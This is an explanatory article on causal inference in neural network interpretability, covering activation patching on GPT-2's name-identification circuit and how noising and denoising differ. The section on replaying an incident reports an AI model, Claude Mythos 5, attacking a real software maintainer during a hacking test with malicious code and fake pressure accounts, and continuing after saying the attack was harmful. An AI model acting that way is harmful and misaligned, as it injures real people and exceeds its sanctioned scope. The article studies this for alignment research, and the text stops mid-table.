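# What full interventional access to an AI system does and does not buy for causal understanding

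## Causal questions about a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine those steps, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen individually by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to the term "causal mechanism", meaning a function that turns some variables of a system (the causes) into others (the effects). In this narrow sense, a claim that part of a network "handles names" is a claim about what would change if that part behaved differently.

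Medicine and economics have dealt with causal claims for much longer than neural network research has, but with less ability to intervene. A researcher who has a network's weights can stop it partway through a calculation, change any number in it and let it continue, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. How much this helps depends on what makes causal questions hard.

### Why correlation does not settle cause

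In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins ask whether one person's looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up too. An observer could watch a few thousand pairs of pedestrians and check whether the second looks up more often after the first has done so. But a loud noise overhead may have made both of them look up. The noise would be a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other.

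This can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the observer records 1,000 occasions, 100 of them with a noise, and the second pedestrian pays no attention to the first. The entries below give how often the second pedestrian looked up.

| | First looks up | First does not |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Quiet | 9 of 90 | 81 of 810 |
| All occasions | 90 of 180 (50%) | 90 of 820 (11%) |

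The bottom row suggests that looking up is highly contagious. Within each of the other rows the first pedestrian makes no difference: the second looks up 90% of the time when there is a noise and 10% of the time when there is none. An observer who wrote down the noise can therefore repair the comparison by making it separately for noisy and quiet occasions and then averaging the two results, weighted by how common each condition is. Statisticians call this adjustment. With $Y$ for the outcome, $A$ for the supposed cause and $C$ for the background conditions, the adjusted effect is

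$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=1, C] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=0, C]\,\big],$$

which here comes to zero, as it should.

Ghassami and Shpitser (2021), in *Partially Intervenable Causal Models*, list the assumptions behind this formula. No confounder may remain once $C$ is held fixed. The outcome observed under $A=a$ must be the one that setting $A$ to $a$ would have produced (consistency). And every value of $A$ must have some chance of occurring under every background condition (positivity, or overlap). If the first pedestrian looked up at every noise, the top right cell of the table would be empty, and we could not calculate what happens when there is a noise and the first pedestrian keeps looking ahead. The University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions*, a chapter of course notes, gives a stricter version in which the chance must stay some fixed distance away from 0 and 1, because estimates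 otherwise become too variable. This matters for the table, where half of the comparison under noise rests on ten occasions.

Even an observer who knew every confounder would face another problem. On any one occasion the first pedestrian either looks up or does not, so the observer sees only one of the second pedestrian's two possible responses. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He defined the effect of a treatment $t$, relative to a control $c$, on a single unit $u$ as $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, and pointed out that nobody can observe both terms for the same unit.

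Holland described two ways around the problem. The scientific solution, as he called it, assumes that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off assumes that the room responds today as it did yesterday (temporal stability) and that the first flick did not alter the wiring (causal transience). The statistical solution estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, ideally by assigning treatment at random. If a coin toss determines when the first pedestrian looks up, noises no longer do, and the plain comparison in the bottom row becomes fair.

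The statistical solution gives only an average effect, which can hide large effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins give a made-up example of a family of twenty Greek gods and mortals awaiting heart transplants. Ten would die if all of them had the operation and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would kill six of them and save six others.

### Stating the question exactly

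The transplant example contains two quantities, the effect on the family and the effect on each member. A researcher has to choose between them before measuring anything. The chosen quantity is called the estimand. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly.

The next step is identification, which means showing that the available evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer. The effect of looking up is identified when the observer has recorded the noises and there are no other confounders. Without that record, the effect is not identified, because the figures of 50% and 11% fit two explanations equally well: looking up spreads from person to person, or noises alone make people look up. Watching another million pedestrians would make the two percentages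 more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. The expression $P(Y \mid A=a)$ is how often $Y$ happens among the cases where $A$ turned out to be $a$, while $P(Y \mid do(A=a))$ is how often $Y$ would happen if someone set $A$ to $a$, regardless of what normally determines it, and let everything downstream follow. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. On the invented street, the second pedestrian looks up on 50% of the occasions when the first one does. If an experimenter made the first pedestrian look up every time, the second would look up $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, of the time. The figure would be the same if the experimenter stopped the first pedestrian from ever looking up.

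Pearl also sorted causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a language model's refusal of harmful requests, where an activation is any value that the network computes internally while processing an input:

- **Association.** Do the activations at some layer go together with refusal? If so, one can predict refusal from that layer.
- **Intervention.** If a researcher overwrites those activations, does the rate of refusal change? In Pearl's notation this compares $P(Y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where $\tilde h$ is the new value, with the ordinary rate.
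- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt the model complied with a harmful request. Would a different activation have made it refuse that time?

Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. For example, a layer's activations may predict refusal perfectly without influencing it, because a confounder computed in an earlier layer could cause both.

### The parts of a transformer

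Most experiments on this subject use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A large share of them use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position it keeps a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. The stream starts out as a code for the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. An attention head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, gives each of them a weight, and writes information from the heavily weighted ones into the stream at the current position. "Attending" to a word means giving its position a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the stream at each position separately. If $x$ is the stream entering a layer and $h_j$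 is the function that head $j$ computes, the layer does this:

$$z = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x' = z + \mathrm{MLP}(z).$$

Because $x$ is added into $x'$, the output of earlier layers can reach later layers without passing through any particular head or MLP. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component of a transformer has such a bypass by construction, and that an attention head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer. When a researcher overwrites one head, only that head's term in the sum changes, and later layers respond to the new term combined with the unchanged ones.

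After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by $d$, the first token is $e^d$ times as probable.

### One activation patch, step by step

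The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored each one by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

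That last figure slightly overstates the model's performance because it compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that some third word often scores higher than both names.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit, a subset of the network's components, that they argued carries out roughly this procedure with 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use that information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this circuit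 the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, so researchers still test new methods on it, even though GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models. Failure on such a well-understood case is a stronger reason to distrust a method elsewhere than success is to trust it.

The basic experiment on such a circuit is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general method. The example below applies it to one name mover, head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9, counting both from zero).

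1. The researcher picks two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt has the same wording with three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and the task has no answer.
2. The network processes the clean prompt (the clean run), and the researcher saves the output of L9H9.
3. The network processes the corrupted prompt (the corrupted run) without interference, and the researcher notes the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Neither name appears in this prompt, so there is nothing in it to favour one over the other.
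4. The network processes the corrupted prompt again. When the calculation reaches L9H9, the researcher overwrites that head's output with the saved one. All later layers recompute from there.
5. The researcher reads the logit difference once more and subtracts the value from step 3.

The estimand is $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, where $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ is the corrupted one, $M$ is the head's output and $Y$ is the logit difference. It is the change in the logit difference when the prompt stays corrupted and only the head takes its clean value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured it on 1,000 pairs of prompts and found an average of 2.575 for L9H9, the largest of all 144 heads. Copying in this head's clean output multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about thirteen, even though the corrupted prompt contains neither name.

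This is interventional evidence, and it rules out the possibility that L9H9 merely correlates with the right answer. But it covers only one head, patched into a run on a corrupted prompt, with one choice of replacement names. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, measures something else and can give a very different number. The figure is also an average over prompt pairs, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the effect across pairs was larger than its mean.

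### What full access covers

Someone who uses a language model through a chat window can vary the prompt and read the reply. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also read every weight and activation, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged. The developer, who also has the training data and the means to train, can produce a new network from altered data or an altered training procedure. "Full interventional access" means all of these abilities together, although most published experiments use only those that the weights alone allow.

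Few sciences have comparable access to what they study. Ghassami and Shpitser note that researchers in statistics and public health usually consider interventions on a handful of variables, such as a treatment or a policy, and treat traits like sex or ethnicity as background because it is hard to say what setting them would mean. In a neural network, a line of code can overwrite any activation. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this ability to intervene lets researchers study neural networks with a rigor that isn't possible for the human brain.

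A researcher who can carry out an intervention may still not know which causal question it answers. Someone who can only observe a system has to cope with hidden common causes, responses that never happen, and combinations of conditions that never occur. Which of these problems disappear when a researcher has full access to a network, which persist, and which new ones arise because the researcher can put the network into any state?

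## What exact reruns and free interventions settle

Full access removes the problem of hidden common causes more completely than it removes any other problem. Doctors and economists face hidden causes because they lack a complete list of what affects what. Someone who holds a network's weights has that list, because the program that runs the network specifies which numbers go into every calculation.

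The standard way to describe a system in causal inference is a structural causal model, which has four parts, $\langle U, V, F, P(u)\rangle$. $U$ contains the variables whose values come from outside the system, and $V$ contains those the system computes. $F$ contains one function for each variable in $V$, and $P(u)$ gives the probability of each set of outside values. For a transformer, $U$ is the prompt, $V$ is all the activations and logits, and $F$ is the arithmetic of the layers with the learned weights filled in. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, states that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The researcher can therefore read every arrow and equation from the code, whereas an economist has to argue for each one in a model of the economy.

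The functions are also deterministic. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. Randomness enters when a researcher samples prompts or interventions to test, or when the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities.

An intervention replaces one function in $F$ with a constant. The formal definition in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) requires every other equation to stay the same. This holds automatically in a network, but it may not when a government fixes the price of bread, because bakers and shoppers may change their behavior in other ways too. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a tiny network receives the input [0, 1], computes the hidden values $h_1 = -0.34$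 and $h_2 = 0.94$, and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is negative. If the experimenter sets $h_1$ to 1.34 and runs the same input again, the output is 0.48, or "true". The whole change of 1.68 is the effect of that intervention on that input, and none of it is due to confounding.

### Two values that always move together

An even smaller network shows why setting a value can reveal causal effects that observing it cannot. Let the input $X$ be either +1 or −1. Two hidden units copy the input, so $H_1 = X$ and $H_2 = X$, and the output copies the first unit, so $Y = H_1$.

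| Run | $X$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ordinary | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $H_2$ set to −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| $H_1$ set to +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

In ordinary runs $H_2$ predicts $Y$ perfectly because $X$ causes both, but $H_2$ has no influence on $Y$. An observer who sees only the first two rows cannot tell this network from one in which $Y = H_2$, or one in which $Y$ is the average of the two units. Adjusting for $H_1$ does not help, because it requires runs that share a value of $H_1$ and differ in $H_2$, and no such runs exist. The table of pedestrians had the same problem in one cell, but here half the table is empty and more observation cannot fill it.

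Two interventions settle the matter. Setting $H_2$ to −1 on the input +1 does not change the output. Setting $H_1$ to +1 on the input −1 raises the output from −1 to +1. Once the experimenter has set $H_2$, $X$ no longer affects its value and cannot confound the result, even if the experimenter doesn't know about $X$.

An experimenter who can change only the prompt $X$ learns that it affects the output, but not by which route, because each change to $X$ changes both hidden units. To find the route, the experimenter has to change $H_1$ or $H_2$ while holding the other fixed.

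Removing the confounding requires putting the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Both interventions in the table produce the same such state, $H_1 = +1$ and $H_2 = -1$. This state distinguishes the candidates because a network with $Y = H_2$ would output −1 there and an averaging network would output 0. An experimenter could keep to a natural combination by setting both units to +1 on the input −1, but would learn nothing more than by changing the input.

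In larger networks too, each activation is a fixed function of the input, so any intervention that changes an activation pairs the input with a value it never produces. This is harmless in the toy network because we know that $Y$ copies $H_1$ whatever $H_2$ is. But a trained network may respond to an unfamiliar combination in a way that reveals little about how it normally works.

### Both outcomes for the same input

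Holland's fundamental problem does not arise for a network. The unit is a prompt, or a pair of prompts, and the researcher runs it once with the intervention and once without. A network whose weights nobody updates is the same on both runs, so the assumptions behind Holland's scientific solution hold by construction. (Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and so change the last few digits, but software settings can usually prevent this.)

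The L9H9 experiment implicitly relied on this. Its average effect summarises 1,000 differences, and the researchers could read off each one. In Hernán and Robins's transplant example, comparable access would show which family members the operation would kill and which it would save.

Patching experiments that measure a logit difference involve no chance, since the logits are computed before any token is chosen. To generate text, a language model turns its logits into probabilities, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, uses them to draw one token at random, appends it and repeats. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out what the rest of the reply would have been if the model had said purple, we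 could replace the word and let the model continue. This is a valid intervention, but the sampler makes fresh random choices. If the new reply ended by thanking the user for asking, nobody could tell whether the change of colour or a different draw was responsible.

Their remedy is to treat the sampler's randomness as one more outside variable in $U$ and hold it fixed. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the sampler draws a random number $U_t$ for every token in the vocabulary, from a bell-like curve known as the Gumbel distribution, and outputs

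$$\arg\max_t \,(\log p_t + U_t).$$

This selects each token with exactly the probability $p_t$, so the text is statistically the same as before. But once the numbers $U_t$ are recorded, they and the prompt fully determine the reply. The researcher changes "blue" to "purple", reuses the recorded numbers and computes the continuation, in this example a remark that it is the color of lavender. To reuse the numbers, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes little memory. Reusing only the random seed would match the draws to the wrong tokens, because the continuation starts partway through the reply. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing, replaying recorded noise after a change to the model's input.

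It matters which sampler produced the text. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a model says blue or green with equal probability, and that after some edit it says blue or red with equal probability. On one occasion, before the edit, it said blue. Would it still have said blue with the edit in place? Here are three samplers that all produce the right frequencies:

- One draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the tokens in the order blue, green, red. Blue occupies the lower half both before and after the edit, so the answer is always yes.
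- Another does the same in the order red, blue, green. Blue occupies the lower half before the edit and red occupies it afterwards, so the answer is always no.
- The Gumbel sampler answers yes two times out of three. Blue's random number has already beaten green's, which makes it more likely than not to beat red's as well.

Rerunning these samplers with fresh randomness cannot distinguish them, however many times it is done, because they produce every output at the same rate. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention and still differ on counterfactuals. This is no obstacle for a researcher who runs the sampler, because they can inspect its code and random draws as well as the weights. Someone who has only the finished text must assume a sampler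 and infer the draws that could have produced the text.

Ravfogel and colleagues did this for texts from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, assuming Gumbel noise, to see how various edits to the models would have changed those texts. Edits aimed at gender also altered continuations that had nothing to do with gender. Comparing two freshly sampled texts would have made this harder to see, because they would have differed even without the edit.

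### Replaying an incident

Once a model acts on the world, nobody can exactly rerun the parts of the episode that happen outside the network. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing models on a hacking exercise with live internet access when some of them took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 counts 10 such runs out of 122. In the most serious one, which AISI (2026) revisited in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning during the run, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character. Would it have stopped if its information had made clear that the maintainer was real?

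Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with that information changed. During a long task, software periodically condenses the history into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16.

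Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay with all 16 edits in place, but in only 3 of 25 when the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". When the team asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. The added facts therefore changed its answers without changing its actions. Because the team chose what the summary contained, no hidden cause can account for these differences.

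How much does this reveal about the original run? Each replay draws new random numbers, so the experiment yields rates. Let $p_0$ be the rate of attack without some change and $p_1$ the rate with it. Among the runs that attack without the change, the share that would still attack with it lies between

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{p_0 + p_1 - 1}{p_0}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p_1}{p_0}\right).$$

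If a model attacked in half the replays both with and without the change, this range would run from 0 to 1, because the change might make no difference to any run or reverse every one of them, just as the three samplers disagreed about "blue". Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays without the prohibition and in 12% with it, so both ends of its range are 12%, apart from sampling error. A replay that attacked without the prohibition would have had roughly a one in eight chance of attacking with it. To go beyond that probability and say what one particular run would have done, the team would need that run's random draws and a way to restore the internet to its state at the time.

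The replays also differ from the incident in ways that more samples cannot correct. A simulator supplied the results of the model's commands, and each replay stopped after 50 turns. The original summary had called the maintainer a "persona", and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording in every replay, even those they left otherwise unedited, so no replay exactly reproduces the model's original input. Mythos 5 rarely wrote that the command results might be simulated (in 9% of replays). This makes the simulator a less likely explanation for the model's persistence, although the check relies on its written reasoning.

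The result of a rerun also depends on where it starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 original runs. This doesn't conflict with the 25 out of 25 in the replays, because the original runs began at the start of the exercise and the replays began with an attack already under way. The replays show how hard it was to stop the model at that point, but not what led it there.

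### Knowing the parts without understanding the whole

Experiments inside an artificial neural network can be rerun exactly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes the advantages of studying such a network over studying a brain. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue. They can read the strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists struggle to map which neurons connect at all. They can also easily silence a neuron or force it to fire. Different laboratories can study the same network for years. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know a particular neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a car detector. Neuroscientists can't share a neuron in this way, because every animal has different neurons and eventually dies.

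Olah also describes an experiment with no close counterpart in a living brain. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the whole head, just an eye, or something in the background that tends to accompany dogs. To find out, a researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step so that the neuron fires more strongly. Anything that appears in the final image is there because it increased the firing. If only an eye appears, the neuron is probably an eye detector. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, also compares artificial networks with brains, from a neuroscientist's perspective, and concludes that proving causality is much easier in artificial networks.

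Even so, this access has not produced a matching degree of understanding. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) grant that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it perfectly reproducible, but they write that researchers understand each part and still do not understand the system. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner write that one could write out a language model in full as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this function would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

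In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular data-analysis methods from neuroscience to a classic computer chip. They could perform any experiment they liked on the chip, and engineers understand its workings at every level. The methods revealed structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

Choosing the questions is difficult, although none of this casts doubt on the causal answers. Even if an experimenter could only switch each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on or off, there would be about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations to try on every prompt, and a complete table of the results would be no easier to understand than the network. An explanation has to be shorter than that, so it has to describe the network with fewer, more meaningful variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that these variables are generally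 not neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit them as physicists posited subatomic particles. Olah similarly concedes in his essay that researchers do not know the range of functions a neuron might perform, so they cannot simply list the hypotheses and test each one.

This also explains an apparent contradiction in Joshi and colleagues' paper. They call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems to deny that anyone can compute what a model would have done. Yet in their refusal example, if changing an activation turns compliance into refusal on one prompt, they accept that the change would have caused refusal in that run.

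Both statements are right, because they concern different variables. A researcher can compute a counterfactual about an activation by overwriting the value, rerunning the prompt and reading the result. But the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful does not specify which numbers to write into which layer. To test that claim, the researcher needs a mapping from activations to the concept of harmfulness, and two mappings that fit ordinary prompts equally well may require different numbers and lead to different replies.

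The toy network has the same gap. Suppose that $X$ is +1 for polite requests and −1 for rude ones, and that every polite request in the data is long and every rude one short. Setting $H_1$ to +1 still raises $Y$ by exactly 2, but the researcher can't tell from this whether the network would have answered differently if the request had been more polite, because $H_1$ could equally well stand for length. Further interventions on $H_1$ would repeat the result. The researcher could separate the two readings by running short polite requests and seeing which value $H_1$ takes. Joshi and colleagues ask for this sort of controlled supervision, with examples in which one property changes while the others stay fixed.

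## Why noising and denoising measure different things

Even a question about a single activation, with no human concept attached to it, can have two correct answers. When a researcher copies the clean output of head L9H9 into the corrupted run, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rises by 2.575 on average. On the same 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. The head therefore multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 13 in the first experiment and by about 1.3 in the second.

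The two numbers differ because the experiments estimate different quantities. Neither number is confounded, and repeating the runs would reproduce both. Access to the weights does not determine which quantity a researcher should estimate.

### Four runs of the network

Denoising means putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising means putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. As before, $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ is the corrupted prompt, $M$ is the component's output, and $Y$ is the logit difference.

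The first L9H9 experiment used denoising. Its effect is the rise in $Y$ from the corrupted run to the patched run, $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$.

To noise, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves $M(a')$, runs the clean prompt and records $Y(a)$, then reruns the clean prompt with $M(a')$ in place of $M(a)$ and records $Y(a, M(a'))$. The effect is the drop in $Y$, $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$.

Together the two procedures produce four outputs:

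| | Everything else clean | Everything else corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ |
| Component corrupted | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a')$ |

"Everything else" means the prompt and every route to the later layers that does not pass through the component. The later layers recompute in each run. Noising compares the two entries in the left column, and denoising compares the two in the right column. Both change only the component, but noising does so with everything else clean and denoising with everything else corrupted.

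Three toy networks show how much the background can matter. Let $B$ stand for everything other than $M$, and let both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a')$ | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $M$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $M + B$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

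In the AND network, restoring $M$ in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because $B$ is still 0, but corrupting $M$ in the clean run changes the output to 0. In the OR network, restoring $M$ changes the output to 1, but corrupting it has no effect because $B$ is still 1. A researcher who used only one procedure would conclude that $M$ is irrelevant in one of these two networks. The procedures agree when the output is the sum of the two contributions.

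### The interaction term

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves a quantity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call INT, for interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

The noising effect minus the denoising effect equals how much the component's effect changes when everything else switches from corrupted to clean. In the toy networks, this difference is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the sum. Epidemiologists call the same formula mediated interaction, for example in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*.

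The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE). It is "pure" because only the component's output carries information from the clean prompt, while every other route still carries information from the corrupted one. The noising effect is PIE plus the interaction (INT), though researchers had generally treated it as the component's own contribution. Because noising is the usual way to measure a component's importance, most published rankings include the interaction.

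The effect of changing the whole prompt splits in a similar way:

$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}.$$

The pure direct effect (PDE) is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, the change in output when everything except the component becomes clean. In the AND network, the total effect of 1 decomposes as 0 + 0 + 1. Neither part has an effect alone, so there is no natural way to say how much of the total is due to $M$. Noising attributes all of it to $M$, while denoising attributes none.

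Two papers that both report a natural indirect effect (NIE) may be reporting results from opposite experiments, because the term is used in two ways. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) uses it for the quantity that denoising computes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a convention that calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses NIE for what noising computes. The word "pure" goes back to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Pearl adopted their definition of the pure direct effect but renamed it "natural".

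These quantities are much harder to measure in people, as an example from Pearl shows. A drug causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. To measure the pure indirect effect through aspirin, a doctor would withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. The patient would not recover, as in the AND network. In practice, the doctor would have to treat the patient to learn the right amount of aspirin, and could then no longer observe that patient untreated. Pearl concluded that ordinary experiments cannot in general identify such effects and worked out what extra assumptions would make it possible.

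With a neural network, the researcher can save $M(a)$ in one run and insert it in another. This solves an identification problem that medical researchers can usually solve only by making assumptions. It works for all four entries in the table, so anyone who has run both noising and denoising has already measured the interaction.

### When the interaction is small

Pearl also explained that the choice of direction makes no difference in a linear system, because moving from one state to another has an effect equal and opposite to moving back. Noising is the reverse of denoising in this sense, so the two would give the same number in a linear network.

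Transformers are not linear, and the residual stream gives every component a bypass whose contents can interact with the component's output. If $h$ is a head's output and $r$ is what its bypass carries, later layers receive only the sum, $r + h$, and the effect of $h$ on them depends on $r$. For instance, they first rescale the stream to a standard size, so the same addition has less effect when the stream is already large. Attention weights must also sum to one, so raising the weight on one word lowers the weight on others.

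Suppose the later layers apply a simple curved function, squaring the total. The total is 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the component and its bypass each add 1 when they become clean. Denoising then gives $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$ and noising gives $3^2 - 2^2 = 5$, so the interaction is 2. If the prompts are more alike, so that the component and bypass each add only 0.1, denoising gives 0.21 and noising gives 0.23. The interaction falls to 0.02, a hundredth of its former size, while the two effects shrink much less. If the later layers instead computed an affine function (a constant plus a fixed multiple of the total, such as $4z + 7$), the two effects would be equal however different the prompts were.

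Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the stream into the logit difference. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how curved the function is. $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass does not change, or if their effects on the output add.

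Their experiments support this. When they gradually moved the patched output of six IOI heads from its clean value to its corrupted one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. They also compared how noising and denoising rank all the heads of a model, using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means one order doesn't help predict the other. In the greater-than task, the model is given a sentence saying that something lasted from, say, 1732 to 17__ and has to complete the later year.

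| Task and model | Change made in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals ("pABC") | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |
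| Greater-than, GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

A rank correlation gives every head the same weight, so two negligible heads that swap ranks count as much as two important ones. The low correlations could therefore exaggerate the practical disagreement, and checking whether they do requires looking at individual heads.

The same theory explains two reassuring results that do not carry over to other cases. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues, who brought this kind of analysis to language models, changed a single pronoun from "she" to "he". They found the two effects nearly equal across attention heads and assumed that there was no interaction. Researchers also test their methods on transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns short hand-written programs into network weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of the 129 such programs in one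 benchmark. Tracr keeps each program variable in a separate part of the stream, so contributions mostly add, and a method can do well on these networks without being tested on interactions.

### What each measure misses in the IOI circuit

With the pABC corruption, the two measures disagree about many of the most important heads in GPT-2 small. The table gives nine of the 26 heads in the circuit, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. It also includes heads from groups not yet introduced. The previous token and induction heads help detect the repeated name. The backup name mover is from a group that becomes more important when the name movers are gone, and the negative name mover pushes towards the wrong name.

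| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
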